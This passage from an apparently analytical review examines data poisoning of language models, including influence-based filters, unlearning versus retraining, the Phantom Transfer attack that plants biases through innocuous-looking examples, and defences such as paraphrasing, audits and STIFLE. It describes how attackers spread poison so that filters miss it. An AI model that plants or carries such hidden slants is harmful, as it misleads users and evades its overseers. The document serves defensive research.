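The loss of 0.004, or 0.4 points on the usual scale, hardly matters. Gradient ascent also reversed most of the models' shift towards copying from the source, so it seems to have undone more than the change in tone.

The recovery percentages are harder to interpret. They are defined as a share of the poisoned examples, but the test uses new articles. If they cover all the new articles, a poisoned model could also score well without treatment. In the 2024 experiments, more than three quarters of T5's news summaries were free of the attacker's behaviour even after 10% contrastive poison. The 85.3% is impressive only if it covers just the articles on which the poisoned model showed that behaviour, and the paper doesn't report how often it did.

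With a thousand poisoned examples scattered at random, each of the ten parts into which SISA splits the training data almost certainly contains some. The models trained on all ten parts therefore need retraining, so SISA saves no retraining.

According to the paper's introduction, its method needs a quarter to a sixth as much computation as full retraining. The measured times don't support this for small summarisers. Calculating the influence scores takes 14 minutes and gradient ascent another 14, for a total of 28. One retraining takes 18 minutes, or 32 including the scores, which are also needed to retrain without the flagged examples. For the larger chatbot-type models, the scores take about three hours and the unlearning eight minutes, while each retraining takes several hours. The method can therefore save a lot of time on a large model, particularly if the firm has to repeat the clean-up.

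### What the missed examples can do

The 100% for retraining is surprising, because the retraining data still included the poisoned examples that the filter had missed. In the example with 10,000 summaries, 200 poisoned ones would remain, or 2.2% of the remaining data. That much trigger-free poison may do little harm, since even 5% had only slight effects in the 2024 experiments.

A trigger changes this, because clean examples without the trigger don't counteract the poisoned ones. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted a small white patch in 1% of the training pictures for an image classifier and labelled them all as the same class. Deleting 80% of the altered pictures and retraining from scratch didn't remove the backdoor, even though only 0.2% of the training data was still poisoned.

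Filtering out most of the poisoned examples would probably hardly change the slant. Yan and colleagues' chatbot was almost as negative about Joe Biden when trained with 52 poisoned examples as with 520, and a filter that removed 80% of the 520 would still leave 104.

Unlearning from an incomplete list of poisoned examples sometimes works better than retraining, because it targets the behaviour itself and doesn't rely on the remaining data being clean. Goel and colleagues removed the effect of the white patch when they had identified only 10% of the altered pictures. They used selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the bad examples than for the rest. But this made the classifier a good deal less accurate, and it failed completely when the poison consisted of labels swapped between two classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later cut the average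 loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Results from other work on unlearning are discouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining". *MUBox* (2025) shows that results for image classifiers vary with the type of attack, even when the defender knows every poisoned example. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods deteriorate quickly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the poisoned examples. The filter for summaries finds only 60% to 80%.

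### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker can respond by spreading the poison over examples with high, medium and low influence. This lowered the filter's recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. Mixing all four kinds of poison in one dataset lowered recall to 85.9%.

If the attacker really spread the poison evenly, the top 20% should contain little more than a third of it, so 73.8% is too high. If that figure again covers only the candidates, the whole procedure may have found about a quarter of the poison. Rewriting a summary may also make an unimportant example influential. That would help the defender, because the attacker couldn't hide the poison simply by choosing unimportant examples.

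Recovery barely changed, from 90.5% under the standard attack to 89.2% and 90.8% under the two modified ones. Either unlearning some of the poison removes the behaviour in general, or the measure isn't sensitive enough to show the difference. A difference of a few points between two methods in this paper means little, because its recovery figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives 78–82% under the modified attacks, and the main results give 85.3% under the standard one.

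### Poison with nothing to find

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned data whose individual examples look ordinary. The examples are very short answers to everyday requests, written by a model biased towards a certain country, religion or politician. Almost none of the answers relate to the favoured subject. In the pro-British data, for example, one answer converts 15 °C to 59 °F and another puts a sentence into the passive voice. A second model trained on such data still acquires the same bias.

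Traits hidden in lists of numbers pass mainly between copies of the same model, but Phantom Transfer also works between different models. Draganov and colleagues measured it by asking each trained model 50 versions of a question such as which president it likes best. The table shows how often it named the planted subject after training on data written by Gemma 3:

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
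|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| Joseph Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |

These results average 51%, compared with 0.25% after training on ordinary short answers. Data written by GPT-4.1 was less effective, averaging 37%, and had almost no effect for Stalin. The paper gives 51% as the average for both sources together, but the figures in its tables average 44%.

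The attacker can't count on success with any particular subject. In a further test with 30 public figures, the largest of three Gemma models named 11 of them at least ten percentage points more often after training. The increase was 54 points for Neil Armstrong, but there was no increase for Angela Merkel, George Orwell or Pablo Picasso at any model size. Draganov and colleagues didn't test the attack on a company.

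The attacker also needs a large share of the data. In Phantom Transfer's main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. For backdoors that produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered rather than the percentage. Phantom Transfer is therefore a danger mainly to a firm that gets most of its fine-tuning data from one supplier.

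Although the paper doesn't discuss it, the poisoned data also lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's ordinary answers but only 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 70% to between 50% and 64%. The gap was smaller with data written by GPT-4.1. A developer could notice such a loss, but only by training a second model on comparable clean data.

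### Eleven defences

The title of the paper promises poison that can survive data-level defences, and the researchers tried eleven. Six of them went through the full set of four models and four subjects:

| Treatment of the data | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Remove 10% of the examples at random | 56% |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the data | 53% |
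| Have a language model look for suspicious themes and remove matches | 53% |
| Tell that model exactly what the attack is and who it favours | 48% |
| Have a language model paraphrase every answer | 36% |

Random removal served only as a control. It can't have strengthened the attack, so the rise in success from 51% to 56% suggests how much the averages vary by chance. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced the attack's success, by about a third compared with random removal. Draganov and colleagues call this reduction marginal, which understates it. With GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing lowered the share of answers naming Reagan from 76% to 24%, although the share for the United Kingdom rose slightly.

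A language model judge that was told about the attack flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. When it wasn't told, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of the clean examples. The same kind of judge found every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the low detection rates here weren't simply due to a poor judge.

The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for outliers among the examples' embeddings, and the attack still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples of all four subjects, which no defender would have in practice. It stopped the attack completely for Stalin, but the attack still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time for the other three subjects.

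### Questioning the finished model

Audits after training did somewhat better. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as an untouched Gemma 3. Asking four direct questions, including what the model's favourite thing was and whom it was loyal to, worked better. A judge model flagged a problem in every audit of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of the audits of the untouched one. It mentioned Reagan, the planted subject, in only 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of the others.

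The comparison is slightly unfair, because the untouched model was a Gemma model in every case, and a judge may find curt answers odd whatever their content. The questions also failed when the model's liking for the subject depended on a trigger. The judge then suspected GPT-4.1 in 20% of the audits and OLMo 2 in none, and never named the subject.

The wording of a question can also affect whether an audit detects a planted preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which treats Phantom Transfer as one of three forms of "covert influence", describes models that answer "Qwen", their own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word. The same models mention the planted animal in everyday answers. An audit of a summariser for slant should therefore include samples of its ordinary summaries.

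### Why one kind of poison is easier to find

The filter for summaries catches a bad example only if it has an unusually large influence and its summary clashes with the article in a way a classifier can recognise. Reversed and toxic summaries meet both conditions because the attacker wrote the unwanted behaviour into each one. But in Phantom Transfer, the answer that 15 °C is 59 °F is correct, so checking it for tone, toxicity, factual errors or bias finds nothing.

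Nobody seems to have tested whether influence ranking would find such examples. None of the eleven defences ranked the data by influence, and the researchers didn't try unlearning. There are reasons to expect the ranking to fail. If every example is poisoned, there are no clean ones to stand out from, and removing the top 20% leaves the other 80%. An example's influence on ordinary answers also may not reflect its influence on how favourably the model describes Reagan. A defender could measure that second influence directly, as Luo and colleagues did for the behaviour they wanted to change, but would first have to suspect that the bias was about Reagan.

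A model's hidden preference can also pass to another model through summaries, even after filtering. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had a model with a favourite animal summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and removed every summary that seemed to refer to the animal. They then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When the animal was a whale, the copy named it as its favourite nearly 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. They didn't test whether such a model also writes slanted summaries, and without slant the preference would be harmless in a summariser.

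### Knowing where the data came from

Provenance records show who supplied each example and, ideally, which model wrote it. Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping these records but don't test whether they help. A defender who has them can compare whole sources, which may reveal poisoning even when no single example looks wrong.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) describes training separate models on data from different sources and favouring the words that several of them support. If a firm buys summaries from three suppliers and only one of the resulting models tends to call a company's results "fantastic", the word gets little support. Egan and colleagues point out that a consensus method assumes only a minority of the datasets carry the trait. The method also keeps the trait out of the combined output but doesn't stop individual models from learning it.

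Their own method, STIFLE, needs several datasets that the same model wrote for different tasks. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A hidden liking should change them in much the same way every time, while the skills differ from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary, the estimated direction of the hidden trait is proportional to

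$$S^{-1}\,\bar\Delta$$

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 9, 9, 1 and 1 in the direction of a skill. The skill has a larger average than the trait (5 compared with 1), but also a much larger variance (16 compared with 0.01). Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.3 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely in the direction of the trait.

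Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and then removed it from a model trained on a tenth. This suppressed the favourite animal with almost no loss of task performance. Greatly amplifying the same direction made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a defender can identify the trait without guessing.

The experiments used one model, with seven billion weights, and did not test backdoors. A preference that appears only after a trigger, or a slant that affects only summaries, might not change the weights consistently enough for the method to find it.

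### A trusted model for comparison

STIFLE also needs a clean base model, because it measures every change against that model. CleanGen, the defence that removed nearly all of the slant from Das and colleagues' chatbots, relied on the original model too.

A defender who lacks an earlier version of the suspect model may still be able to build a comparison model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on a small collection of harmless text. Harmless text rarely contains the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it in meaning. The paper reports that this reliably reveals hidden behaviour in several models,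 without knowledge of the trigger. If a slant were tied to one company, the defender might therefore notice it from an article about a competitor.

### Retraining without the supplier

Retraining is the surest remedy if the defender can remove all of the poison, and records of where each example came from make that easier. A firm that distrusts a supplier can drop everything the supplier sent without deciding which examples are bad. The retrained model should then behave like the controls in *Phantom Transfer*. These were the same models trained on short answers from a teacher that had not been given a liking for the target subject, and they almost never named that subject.

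It also matters that retraining starts from a clean base model. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead continued training a slanted summariser on clean articles, about 15% of the slant remained. Mixing clean data into a poisoned set weakens the Phantom Transfer attack too, but Draganov and colleagues note that this requires a lot of trusted data. Clarke and colleagues found that such mixing strengthens some backdoors.

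Thota and Nilizadeh retrained a summariser in 18 minutes, so for models of that size, computing time is no reason to keep suspect data. Replacing the good examples that are discarded with the supplier's bad ones will usually cost more, especially in fields such as law or medicine, where a qualified person has to write or check every summary.
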